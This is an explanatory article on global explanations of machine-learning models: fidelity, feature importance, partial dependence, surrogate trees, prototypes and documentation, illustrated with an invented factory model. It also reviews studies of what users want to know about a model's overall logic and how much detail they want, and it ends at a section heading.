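# Why users ask how an AI model decides overall, and how much detail to give them

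## What a global explanation is and how one is made

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it concerns machine-learning models. A model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns an output, such as a label, a score or a probability. A learning algorithm, rather than a programmer, builds the procedure from training data, a collection of past cases that often come with the right answers. Liao's slides *Questioning the AI* use a toy model that tells apples from cakes. It is trained on labelled apples and cakes, and its inputs, called features, are colour, shape and smell. A bank's model might use the applicant's income as a feature, and a hospital's might use the patient's age.

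Some models are small enough to read in full, but many are too large because they combine hundreds of sub-models or contain millions of adjustable numbers. Others are unreadable only because their owners keep them secret. People call both kinds black boxes, and they ask for an explanation when they cannot read the model itself.

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose predicted risk is 15% where the average is 10%: age adds two percentage points, blood pressure adds four, and current medication subtracts one. A global explanation is an account of how a model decides across all the cases it handles, such as "Predicted risk rises with blood pressure, and more steeply in older patients." *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial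 Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) links global explanations to the user's mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. Someone with a good mental model of the risk calculator can guess roughly what it will return for the next patient.

A global explanation has no single standard form and can be one sentence, a ranking, a chart, a small decision tree, a handful of cases or a document. Each form answers a somewhat different question. The easiest way to see what each one leaves out is to use them all to explain a model whose rule is already known.

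### An invented factory

The factory that follows, and every number about it, is invented. It makes parts in an oven, and a model flags some of them for inspection. The model has three features, each with a yes-or-no value: whether the oven was hot, whether the air was humid, and whether the material came from a new supplier. It flags a part in two situations:

- the oven was hot and the air was humid; or
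- the material came from the new supplier and the oven was not hot.

Over some period the factory makes 1,000 parts, which fall into eight kinds.

| Oven hot | Air humid | New supplier | Parts | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 400 | pass |
| no | no | yes | 60 | flag |
| no | yes | no | 200 | pass |
| no | yes | yes | 40 | flag |
| yes | no | no | 120 | pass |
| yes | no | yes | 30 | pass |
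| yes | yes | no | 120 | flag |
| yes | yes | yes | 30 | flag |

The model flags 250 parts, a quarter of the total. Real models have more features and messier rules, but even in this one the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction. The supplier matters only when the oven is not hot, and humidity matters only when it is. Interactions cause most of the problems described below.

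### One sentence, and how to score it

A global explanation can be as short as one sentence. For *Questioning the AI* (2020), the study behind the slides, Liao, Gruen and Miller interviewed 20 designers and other product staff at IBM about what users want to know. One interviewee thought "keywords matching" was enough to explain how the AI worked. For the factory, a manager might write "the model flags parts from the new supplier", or "the model flags parts when the oven is hot and the air is humid". Both sound reasonable, and a reader can't tell from the wording which is better.

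One way to compare them is to treat each sentence as a tiny model in its own right. A surrogate model is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, that someone builds to imitate a complex one so that people can read it. The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model it imitates. *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) gives a formula that amounts to

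$$F = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases, and $m_i$ is 1 when the surrogate's output for case $i$ matches the original model's and 0 when it does not. So one counts the matches and divides by the number of cases. When the outputs are numbers rather than labels, exact matches are rare, and the same source takes the gap between the two outputs as a fraction of the larger one, averages it over all cases and subtracts it from 1. A surrogate that always returns 80 where the model returns 100 scores 0.8.

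A surrogate is compared with the model's outputs, not with the truth, as *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) states. If the factory's model wrongly flags a sound part, a faithful surrogate flags it too.

| Explanation | Agrees with the model (of 1,000 parts) | Flags it accounts for (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| "Flags nothing" | 750 | 0 |
| "Flags parts from the new supplier" | 850 | 130 |
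| "Flags parts when the oven is hot and the air humid" | 900 | 150 |
| The full rule | 1,000 | 250 |

The supplier sentence misses the 120 flags on hot, humid parts from the old supplier and predicts flags for 30 new-supplier parts that the model passes. The heat-and-humidity sentence never predicts a flag that the model does not give, but it omits the other route to a flag, which accounts for 100 parts. Its fidelity is 90%, and it leaves 40% of the flags unexplained.

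Both of those figures are correct. They diverge because most parts pass, and almost any sentence about flags gets most of the passes right for free. The top row of the table is there to make this plain: an explanation with no content at all scores 75%. If the model flagged one part in ten instead of one in four, "flags nothing" would score 90%. A fidelity figure therefore needs two companions, the score of the empty explanation and the share of the interesting outputs that the explanation accounts for. (Researchers separate the same two failings under the names soundness, how far what an explanation says is true of the system, and completeness, how much of the system it describes, and have tested both on people.)

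Papers disagree about how much fidelity is enough. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) reports that small trees had about 88% to 91% fidelity to neural networks on six data sets, and it calls a tree with the average fidelity of 89% trustworthy as an explanatory tool "in most cases". It argues that some disagreement on difficult cases is desirable, because a network that matched its tree perfectly would have no advantage over the tree. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar figure. It argues that if an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, a reader who cannot tell which 10% cannot trust the explanation or the model behind it. The factory example suggests that the percentage alone cannot settle this, because it also matters which cases the explanation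 misses. If the missed tenth were scattered at random among borderline parts, the manager could live with it. Here it is every flag that the new supplier caused, so a manager who relied on the sentence would never think of calling the supplier.

### A list of inputs

Listing the model's features takes about as little effort as writing a sentence. For the factory, the list is oven temperature, humidity and supplier. It is entirely true, but it can't be used to predict the model's decisions, so it has no fidelity to measure.

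Even a plain list of a model's inputs is useful. Liao and colleagues found that many of the user questions they collected about a model's overall logic were about its top features, or about whether it used a certain feature. The answer matters in Rudin's example of COMPAS, a commercial model that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS does not depend on how serious the current crime is, so judges have to weigh that separately. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this, and they could learn it from a list of the model's inputs.

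The list does not show which features matter much, in which direction they affect the output, or how they combine. It can also lead readers to assume wrongly that a feature missing from the list has no bearing on the output. In the criminal records Rudin worked with, age and criminal history are both correlated with race, so a model that does not use race as an input can still produce outputs that differ by race.

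### Feature importance

Feature importance adds weights to the list of inputs, ranking each by how much the model's outputs depend on it. There are several ways to compute it. In a random forest, which pools the outputs of many decision trees, the software can add up how much each feature helps to separate the classes wherever a tree uses it. Permutation importance is a more general method that requires only a model you can run and a set of cases with known right answers.

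1. Run the model on the cases and record its error.
2. Take one feature and shuffle its values among the cases, leaving everything else alone. Each part keeps its own oven temperature and humidity but gets the supplier of some other part.
3. Run the model again and record the new error.
4. Compare the two errors, then repeat for every other feature.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express the comparison as a ratio that they call model reliance:

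$$MR = \frac{\text{error with the feature scrambled}}{\text{error without scrambling}}$$

A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error, and 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Values below 1 can occur when a model has a relationship backwards, so that scrambling the feature reduces the error.

Suppose that all of the factory model's outputs are right. The ratio would then divide by an error of zero, so it makes more sense to count new errors. Of the 1,000 parts, 160 come from the new supplier, so after shuffling each part has a 16% chance of carrying the "new supplier" label. Shuffling can change the output only for the 700 parts from an oven that was not hot. Of these, 100 had the label, and on average 84 lose both the label and their flag. The other 600 did not have the label, and on average 96 gain both the label and a flag. That makes 180 errors. The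 same calculation gives 183 for the oven and 150 for humidity.

The ranking is oven, supplier, humidity, with similar scores. A manager who reads it learns that all three features matter, but little else. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that an importance score does not indicate the direction of a feature's effect, the value at which the feature starts to matter, or its interactions with other features. The scores of 183, 180 and 150 therefore don't show that the new supplier makes flags more likely, or that it does so only when the oven is not hot. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) adds that permutation importance does not measure the size of a feature's effect on the output either. The supplier's score of 180 is a number of errors, not the supplier's effect on the flag rate.

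Features that move together cause a further problem. Suppose the factory's oven has two thermometers with nearly identical readings, and the model uses both. Either one could be removed without much loss. But shuffling one thermometer's readings gives some parts one hot reading and one cold reading, which never happens in the factory. The model may do badly on those parts, which can make a nearly redundant thermometer look indispensable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that the resulting rise in error need not disappear even as the two features become almost perfect copies.

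Importance is also a property of a particular model, not of the problem it solves. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a random forest and a logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, on the same 1,189 heart-disease records. Both ranked chest pain and a feature of the heart's electrical trace near the top, but their rankings differed. Fisher and colleagues consider it normal for many models to fit the same data almost equally well while relying on different features, and call this the Rashomon effect. Instead of a single figure for each feature, they propose reporting a range, from the least to the most that any well-performing model relies on it. That range is useful to someone studying heart disease, but someone who has bought a particular model needs the figure for that model.

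### Partial dependence

Partial dependence supplies the direction that importance lacks. It is the average output of a model when one feature is set to the same value for every case. With $f$ for the model, $v$ for the chosen value and $x_C^{(i)}$ for all the other features of case $i$, the formula is

$$PD(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v, x_C^{(i)}\right)$$

In practice, an analyst overwrites one column in the table of cases with $v$, runs the model on the altered table and averages the outputs, then repeats this for the next value. For a numerical feature, the averages form a curve. The textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* shows one for a model that predicts daily bicycle rentals. Predicted rentals climb with temperature up to about 20 degrees Celsius, flatten, and dip slightly around 30. The chapter reports that lay people usually grasp the idea quickly.

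In the factory example, if we overwrite the supplier column with "old" for all 1,000 parts, only the 150 flags for heat and humidity remain, so the flag rate is 15%. If we overwrite it with "new" instead, those 150 flags remain and all 700 parts from an oven that was not hot also get one, so the flag rate is 85%.

The rise from 15% to 85% is an average across two groups of parts and doesn't describe either one. For the 300 parts from a hot oven, the supplier makes no difference, because the same half get a flag with either one. For the other 700, the new supplier raises the rate from zero to 100%. A manager who sees only the average could wrongly conclude that the new supplier makes a flag much more likely, whatever else is going on.

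The oven's overall effect is more misleading. Setting it to "hot" for every part raises the flag rate from 16% to 39%, so heat appears to cause flags. Yet for the 90 parts made in dry air with the new supplier's material, a hot oven removes the flag. The chapter on partial dependence describes an extreme case, in which a feature raises the output for half the cases and lowers it by the same amount for the other half. The curve is then flat, and the feature appears to do nothing.

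The remedy is to stop averaging over all cases. *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots*, in the documentation of the widely used software library scikit-learn, recommends drawing one line per case when features interact. These lines show that the cases differ, but not which feature separates them. Finding that feature requires splitting the cases into groups and drawing a curve for each. The textbook chapter does this with a model that predicts a penguin's sex from its measurements. Across all penguins, the model predicts that heavier ones are less likely to be female, but for one of the three species weight hardly matters. Splitting the factory's parts by oven temperature works equally well, but someone has to think of the oven, and the explanation gets longer.

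The method has two other limits. First, overwriting a column can create unrealistic cases. In a model of walking speed, setting everyone's height to two metres produces some two-metre-tall people who weigh less than 50 kilograms, and the average includes them. Second, the result is causal only for the model. Changing the supplier entry changes the model's flags, but that doesn't show whether the new supplier's material causes defects.

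### Surrogate trees and rules

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions. Like a well-chosen sentence, it can express an interaction between features, which an importance ranking or a partial dependence curve for one feature cannot do. For the factory, a tree needs three questions. Was the oven hot? If so, was the air humid? If not, did the material come from the new supplier? A yes to either follow-up question means a flag, and a no means a pass. This tree gives the same result as the model for all 1,000 parts. Reading off the two paths that end in a flag recovers the model's rule, and any tree can be turned into if-then rules the same way.

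Real models don't have their rule written down, so someone has to grow the tree from the model's behaviour. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes an early method called TREPAN. TREPAN first runs the network on the training cases and replaces the true labels with the network's outputs. It then finds the question that best separates the outputs, splits the cases by the answer, and repeats the search within each branch. Ordinary tree-growing runs short of cases as the branches get narrower, but TREPAN can make up new cases that fit a branch and run the network on those as well.

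The next branch to split is the one with the highest score, which is the share of all cases that reach the branch multiplied by the share of those cases that the tree currently gets wrong. If a factory tree starts with the supplier question, and the new-supplier branch scores 0.03 and the old-supplier branch 0.12, the old-supplier branch is split first. Growth stops when a branch almost certainly contains only one kind of output, or when the tree reaches a size limit set only to keep the tree readable.

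Craven and Shavlik set that limit at 15 questions and tried TREPAN on four tasks, including predicting heart disease and recognising the stretches of DNA that code for proteins. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. TREPAN's trees also predicted more accurately than trees grown directly from the data with a standard method. On heart disease, they were 81.8% accurate, compared with 71.0% for the standard method's trees and 84.5% for the network itself. On the DNA task, TREPAN's trees averaged 10 questions and the standard method's averaged 155.

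A readable tree is not always a faithful one, even when a faithful tree of the same size exists. The factory tree above starts with the oven and matches all 1,000 outputs with three questions. A procedure that always picks the most informative single question would start with the supplier, since the supplier alone accounts for 850 outputs. With one more question on each branch, this second tree would be as long as the first but would still match only 850 outputs, so its fidelity would be 15 percentage points lower. A manager who saw only the second tree would have no reason to suspect that a perfect one existed.

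A surrogate can sometimes match the original model exactly. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to convert any random forest into the smallest single tree that behaves identically. That tree may still be large, and a tree with thousands of questions is no easier to use than the forest. Even checking whether a given tree matches a given forest on every possible input is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the models grow.

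An approximate tree therefore leaves out whatever did not fit under the size limit. Liao and colleagues note that a user can trace a single case through a surrogate tree to see why the model gave its output, but the approximation may not hold for that case.

Rudin's more serious objection is that an explanation can match a model's outputs without giving the model's reasons. Suppose that all of the new supplier's material, and nothing else, goes through the night shift. The sentence "flags parts from the night shift" would then have the same fidelity as the supplier sentence, although the model has no information about shifts. Rudin argues that something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model that included race to COMPAS's scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. On Rudin's account, COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation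 with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such approximations "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations. The name has not caught on, but it is accurate, because fidelity measures only whether the predictions match.

### Typical examples

A global explanation can also consist of a few cases that represent each output well, often called prototypes. People see each case together with what the model did. Ma notes that designers who use examples this way often present them while people are getting to know a system.

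For the factory, the most common kind of passing part was made from the old supplier's material, in dry air, with the oven not hot. The most common kind of flagged part was also made from the old supplier's material, but in humid air with the oven hot. Someone who sees only these two examples will probably arrive at the heat-and-humidity sentence and miss the supplier. It helps to add an untypical example, a flagged part made from the new supplier's material in dry air with the oven not hot. But the three examples also fit the rule "flag if the air is humid or the supplier is new", which is simpler than the real rule and wrong about 230 parts.

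Examples generally have this weakness because they contain no rule, so people supply their own. The choice of examples is also partly subjective. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* lists two such limits of the method: the selection depends heavily on how one measures similarity between cases, and someone has to decide how many to show.

A related technique groups local explanations instead of cases. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes a method that groups similar maps, each showing which parts of a picture mattered to an image model. For a model that recognised horses, it produced four groups. In one the model relied on the horse and rider, in another on hurdles and other surroundings, and in the remaining two on a copyright tag that happened to appear on many of the horse pictures. A person can take in four groups, while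 looking through thousands of separate maps is impractical. But the method doesn't label the groups, so someone still has to work out what the pictures in each one have in common.

### Documents on training data and performance

The remaining form describes the model's training data and overall performance rather than its logic. Ma counts such documentation as a global explanation because it helps people understand the model. According to Liao's slides, a document on data usually covers where the data came from, how many cases there are, which populations they include and what biases they may have. A document on performance covers accuracy and known strengths and limitations. These documents are often called fact sheets, data sheets or model cards, and developers of language models publish them too.

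Even good performance figures do not reveal how a model decides, because two models with the same accuracy can rely on different features. This is called the Rashomon effect. The figures also may not hold for new cases. Ma notes that developers estimate accuracy on data they have set aside, and people then use the model on new cases.

But documents can show how much evidence supports a rule, which the model's outputs cannot. The bicycle model predicts no fall in rentals as wind speed rises from 25 to 35 kilometres an hour. The textbook chapter's author finds this implausible and attributes it to too few windy days in the training data. In the factory, the rule that the supplier makes no difference in a hot oven applies to 60 out of 1,000 parts. A tree diagram would show that branch in the same way as all the others. If the training data contained only three such parts, a manager could learn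 this from a document about the data and would have good reason to inspect the next few by hand.

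## Who asks how the whole model decides, and why

The form of explanation worth making for the factory manager depends on what the manager wants to know, and researchers have often guessed at that. Liao and colleagues complained in 2020 that much of the field relied on researchers' own intuition about what makes a good explanation. They conducted interviews at IBM to find out what users ask. The study became one of the most cited in the field, and designers still draw on it, as Bryan-Kinns (2026) did for a card kit called *Explainable AI Design Cards*.

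### A bank of questions

Liao and colleagues treat an explanation as an answer to a question, so they began by listing questions. They sorted existing explanation methods by what each can tell a user and wrote down the questions each kind could answer. Then they added factual questions about the training data, the output and the performance, which gave them nine categories in total. The examples here are invented for the factory model.

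| Category | What someone at the factory might ask |
|---|---|
| Input | Which parts did the model learn from? |
| Output | What should I do with a flagged part? |
| Performance | How often does it flag a sound part? |
| How | What does it go by when it flags parts? |
| Why | Why did it flag this part? |
| Why not | Why didn't it flag that one? |
| What if | Would it flag this part if the air had been dry? |
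| How to be that | What would have to change for this part to pass? |
| How to still be this | What could change without removing the flag? |

The "how" category holds the global questions. The five categories below it start from a single case.

The 20 interviewees were designers and other product staff whose work includes finding out what users need. They covered 16 products, mostly tools for analysis and decision support. Eleven of the products already gave users some description of the data or the algorithm, and six explained individual outputs. In an interview of 45 to 60 minutes, each person picked a product, described its users, and listed the questions those users would ask. The researchers then presented the question bank as a set of cards and asked whether users asked, or might ask, each kind of question. If there was time, the interviewee also ranked the cards by priority.

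From about 1,000 minutes of recordings, the researchers extracted 607 passages related to explanation and found 170 user questions. Of these, 124 fell within the nine categories. Of the other 46, 22 applied to only one product, such as a request for the summary of an article. Without those 22, the bank covered 124 of 148 questions, or 84%. The remaining 24 included questions about how a system changes over time, what a technical term means, and what experiences other people have had with the system. The researchers added these to the bank.

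The 84% is probably a little too high, because some of the 170 questions came up after the interviewee had seen the cards, which may have prompted them.

### Five motives

The interviewees gave five reasons for explaining a system. The most immediate was to inform users' decisions. A designer of a supply-chain tool said users need to know why the system predicts that something will be late, because the reason determines what they do next. They can't do much about a weather delay, but a quick phone call may solve a smaller problem.

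Users also want to evaluate what a system can do. Before adopting it, they may check the quality of its data, whether it would work in their own setting, and whether its logic fits what they know about their field. Once they adopt it, they need to know where it fails. Some want to adapt their own behaviour to the system. For example, users of a product that extracted information from clinic notes wanted to know how it did this so that they could change the way they took notes. Others want to improve the system by correcting its data or its mistakes. The fifth motive is ethical duty, which applies to the people who build the product, several of whom felt responsible for explaining something that could harm others.

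In the slides on the study, Liao and colleagues pair two of these motives with questions. People who want insight for a decision ask "why" and "how to be that", while people evaluating a system ask about its performance and "how". In the paper, the interviewees connect global explanations with evaluating a system, learning to work with it, and improving it. Ethical duty isn't tied to a single kind of question, but some of the checks it involves are global. For example, an auditor can't rule out that a model uses race by looking at one case, because race may have played a part in others.

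The motives seem to differ in how many cases the person's next action will affect. The supply-chain manager is about to act on one late delivery, while someone who buys a system, retrains it or changes how they write notes for it is acting on every future case. The reasons for one output are a poor guide to a decision that affects so many cases.

### People who answer for all the outputs

Liao and colleagues report that the need for global explanations was prominent among users in a "quality-control role" and among those who could adjust the model or how the company collected its data. One interviewee worked on a sales inventory tool. The company using it wanted to know which product attributes mattered most so that it could get the manufacturer to include them in the data.

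Liao and colleagues do not define "quality-control role". A reasonable reading is a job that includes checking whether a system's inputs or outputs are good enough, at any point from purchase to daily use. The reading has to be about that broad because they also use the phrase for people who ask about training data as they start to use a system. At the factory, it would cover both the manager who decides whether to buy the model and an engineer who reviews a month of flags. An inspector holding one flagged part mostly needs to know what to look for on that part. The engineer may have to account for 250 flags, and after spending a long time reading 250 separate reasons, would still have to find the pattern.

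The interviewees also agreed that users with a background in AI or analytics were more likely to seek global explanations. This makes the finding about roles harder to interpret. People who can adjust a model usually know something about models, so their training, their job, or both could lead them to ask, and it's impossible to tell which from twenty interviews with designers.

### How much they want to know

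For anyone writing an explanation, the study's most useful finding is that many of the users' questions were only about the top features or a single feature, while most methods for explaining a whole model try to explain its overall logic. Users with a background in AI also asked a small number of questions about the model's technical details.

The final question bank shows the same spread. It has ten questions in the "how" category, which Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) reprint in *Information That Matters*. Five are about features: which ones the system considers, whether it uses a particular one, how it weighs them, how one of them affects the predictions, and which come top. Three ask about the logic or rules in general. The other two, on the type of algorithm and its parameters, are technical. (These are kinds of question, and do not show how many people asked each.)

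Even the general questions are hard to tell apart. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) used the question bank to classify what art historians said while they worked with an image-search tool. They often matched the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?" So a product team shouldn't assume that a user who asks about the "logic" wants a decision tree.

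One of the IBM interviewees could not imagine a doctor in the middle of their work thinking "I'm so busy, let me read more about this AI", but expected that doctors would want "some kind of confirmation about how it makes decisions". On this view, doctors would still want a global explanation, but a short one. Liao and colleagues concluded that designers need to find the appropriate level of detail, and suggested that future work answer "how" questions at several levels. Experiments have since measured the burden of reading explanations.

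Another interviewee, who worked on a tool for clinical decisions, was more sceptical about explaining the system's reasoning at all. This interviewee said that doctors already know how to choose a treatment and dislike a system that presents its rationale for them to accept or reject. They would rather discuss the output than how the system arrived at it. The two views are compatible if doctors need only a short confirmation to decide whether the tool is worth using, and all their later questions are about the patient.

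Local questions got more attention. Interviewees often ranked "why" at the top, and it came up for every product. It usually followed a surprise. One interviewee said the likely question in everyday use is how the system arrived at an answer the user did not expect. Global questions can still be important even if they come up less often. One may arise only once, before a hospital buys a tool, while a local question arises every time the tool returns something odd.

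### When the question comes up

Timing accounts for part of the difference. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) say that users need to know how a system works during first instruction and practice, and need reasons in particular cases during use. In the IBM interviews, one designer similarly expected questions about data and output early on rather than in "day-to-day, or transaction-to-transaction interactions", and thought that questions go from broad to very specific as trust grows.

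Work on planning software, which produces a sequence of actions for a person to approve, gives some further support. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) reports that users mostly asked global questions during initial development, when they wanted to check that the underlying model was correct and that they understood it. These questions usually began with "how" or "what", while local questions usually began with "why".

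Some designs explain the whole system first and individual decisions later. *I think you need help! Here's why* (2024) describes a game that recognises players' facial expressions and offers hints. Players watched a five-minute video on how the system generally works before play began. They could then press buttons whenever they wanted to see the reasons for a particular reading of their face. The researchers put these explanations on demand to avoid overloading people.

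Experiments do not always follow the pattern. A few of the studies that Mueller and colleagues reviewed gave participants global information in the opening instructions, but most explained only individual outputs and left people to work out the general picture themselves. Leaving out the global information may be a mistake. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) cites a study by Alam in which local explanations raised people's immediate satisfaction, while global ones affected their final judgement of how well they understood the system. A team that measures only immediate satisfaction could easily conclude that nobody needs global explanations.

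Users may ask the global question again after the first week. Liao and colleagues list several other moments when users need some kind of explanation, including a breakdown and a visible change in the system. Sipos and colleagues added a question to the bank about how updates have affected a system. If the factory's software supplier replaces the model overnight, what the manager learned about the old model may be wrong for the new one, which the manager has to learn from the beginning.

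### Asking users directly

All of the IBM evidence is second-hand because designers spoke for users. Liao and colleagues say that they therefore cannot claim a complete analysis of what users need. The designers all worked for one company, mostly on products for high-stakes tasks, where people may want more explanation than usual. The study also predates ChatGPT, though some of the products were older chatbots.

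The researchers soon went to some users themselves. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, set out a procedure for product teams in four steps:

1. Ask users what they would want to know about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like.
2. Group the questions and decide which groups matter most.
3. With the engineers, choose explanation methods that can answer those groups.
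4. Design the screens, test them against what users said they needed, and revise.

The team tried this on a system that predicts which patients are at risk of events such as unplanned hospitalisation. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions. All nine asked "why", six asked what they could do to lower a patient's risk, five asked about the training data, and four asked about performance. The team prioritised these four types of question, which did not include "how".

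One participant who asked about the algorithm had long experience with AI. She asked which model it was and why the developers had chosen it, but only after the interviewer had probed for what would make her comfortable using it. She wanted only "a little bit of background" on one cheat sheet, so that she would know when to rely on her own clinical experience instead. This matches what the designers had said about AI training and brevity.

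The clinicians differed from the designers' picture in other ways. The IBM interviewees had repeatedly ranked performance at the bottom and mentioned only three questions about what would change an output. Nearly half of the clinicians asked about performance, and two thirds asked how to get a different result. The designers were right that users don't ask for accuracy figures, since none of the clinicians' performance questions mentioned a standard metric. The clinicians wanted to know which patients the system might do worse on, which is also a question about the whole system. Questions about training data are too, if documents count as global explanations. On this broader count, the clinicians were quite interested in the system as a whole, but much less interested in its algorithm.

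Users of Merlin, an app that identifies birds, gave a similar answer. *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) surveyed 20 of them using questions from the question bank, and most or all were curious about every category in it. But when asked how much effort they would make to find out, half said something close to "I wouldn't go tremendously out of my way". The exceptions were three people who worked with AI and three with an unusually strong interest in birds. Asking people only whether they'd like to know something will therefore overstate the demand.

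But all 20 users wanted information that would help them use the app better. Several wanted a general understanding of what it could and could not do, and some had already tried to get one by playing it the sounds of other animals or trimming a recording to see whether the answer changed. These users had no control over the model, but they asked how it worked overall because they could change what they gave it.

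Global questions were far more common in the study by Schmude and colleagues, who recruited 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered an Austrian system that predicts job-seekers' chances of employment, and the other half considered a wristband that detects falls. Participants could question a researcher for 30 minutes before voting on whether to adopt the system, and they saw a shortened question bank only in the second half of that time. Six of their 388 questions were about how the system would handle a particular case.

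That ratio is largely due to the set-up. Participants were deciding whether to adopt a system and had seen no outputs, so they had little to ask "why" about. Their choice of questions is more informative. They asked 31 questions about which features the system considered and why, most of them before seeing the bank, which therefore couldn't have prompted those questions. All but three were about the employment system. For the wristband, people asked what it could do and whether they could shower with it. People apparently want to know a model's inputs when those inputs are facts about themselves, such as age or nationality, and when a low score could harm them.

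They also asked what the system was for. Participants who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind it, and those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. The art historians in the study by Sipos and colleagues often asked who had made their tool. An account of how the model decides, however detailed, doesn't answer questions about the system's purpose or who made it. Molaei (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, reached a similar conclusion from studies of self-driving cars and recommended explanations that cover the wider social and technical setting as well as the model.

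More recent results differ on how much global explanations help users, perhaps because the tasks differ. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies in which such explanations improved understanding with others in which they only added to the workload. They tended to help when people had to judge a prediction from data, such as the risk that someone will reoffend, and wanted to know what each variable contributed. They made no difference when people could check the answer by reading the source text. In *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), participants relied about equally on local and global explanations when judging how far to trust a model.

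Beginners may need to learn what a model is before a ranking of features is of much use to them. *Conversational Explanations* (2025) reports that when non-experts could discuss an explanation, a large portion of their questions were of the type "What is a deep learning model?"

The newest studies mostly support the busy doctors' preference for short explanations. In *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026), factory workers and developers who tried a system that explains manufacturing models preferred a concise summary first, with optional detail after it. *GLARE* (2026) argues further that users rarely need a summary of the entire model, because they arrive with a specific suspicion, for example that an image model recognises wolves by the snow behind them. The paper presents a tool for answering such questions, so this claim is closer to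 a premise than a finding, but it agrees with what the IBM designers reported six years earlier.

Chat assistants have not obviously increased demand for explanations. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) classifies the risks that users of these assistants report, and only 1.23% concern explanation. This is weak evidence about demand, since people can want an explanation without regarding its absence as a risk. One user guessed that the average person wants "summaries, not the entire thinking logic". Many of these users needed an explanation only occasionally, and it mattered mainly when the stakes were high and they had to verify an answer.

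## What counts as understanding a model's overall logic

To judge whether a short account of a model is long enough, a product team needs to know what readers should be able to do after reading it. Understanding can be functional, which means knowing what a system will do with a given input, or structural, which means knowing how it works inside. Most people understand a fridge functionally. They know what happens when they turn the dial, but couldn't describe the refrigeration cycle.

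A person can have either kind of understanding without the other. The factory manager who wrongly thinks the model's flags depend on the night shift can predict them as well as one who knows they depend on the supplier. An engineer who has read the code of a random forest knows how its trees vote, but may be unable to predict its output for the next loan applicant. People who choose a system or work with it mostly need functional understanding, because they want to know what it will do with their own cases.

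### Three ways to check

Researchers usually test functional understanding by asking people to predict a model's outputs for new cases. The score is the share of predictions that match the model's output if the output is a label, or the average gap between the two if it is a number.

As with fidelity, the score means little without a baseline. The choice of cases also matters, since almost anyone will look knowledgeable on a test of obvious cases.

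Two easier checks are asking people to rate their own understanding, which takes seconds, and asking them to describe how the model decides. A description shows what people believe, but someone has to grade it, and people can sometimes predict a system well without being able to describe its logic.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) used all three checks on the same people. The model was a random forest that used seven facts, including credit history and number of dependents, to predict the risk that a borrower would default. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk for each. Colours in the cells showed how far each fact had pushed that prediction up or down, so every row was a local explanation, and participants had to work out the general pattern. They could load more requests or invent one. They then described the model's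 behaviour in 50 to 100 words, answered eight prediction questions and saw their results. After each step they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

Forty people did this on a video call with a moderator, and 107 did it alone online. On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight predictions right and the online group got 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. These scores slightly understate people's accuracy, because six of the questions asked for one of five risk bands and a near miss counted as wrong. People were about one band off on average, but they had still learned much less than they thought.

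| When people rated their understanding | Moderated group | Online group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After describing the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features. The online group rated itself above 4 before seeing any explanation.

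Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, after they found that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower once they had to explain how the devices worked. In the loan study, 48% of the moderated group lowered their ratings after writing a description, compared with only 25% of the online group, which spent much less time writing. Answering the prediction questions did not lower the average rating in either group. Most of the online group noticed their overconfidence only when they saw their scores.

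A drop in confidence is expected after a bad test result, but it also suggests that the earlier ratings were too high. We can't tell how much the explanations helped, because nobody took the prediction test before seeing them. The online group's self-ratings rose by 0.42 points with the explanations, so a team that measured only those ratings would have reported a success.

### Learning a ranking rule from examples

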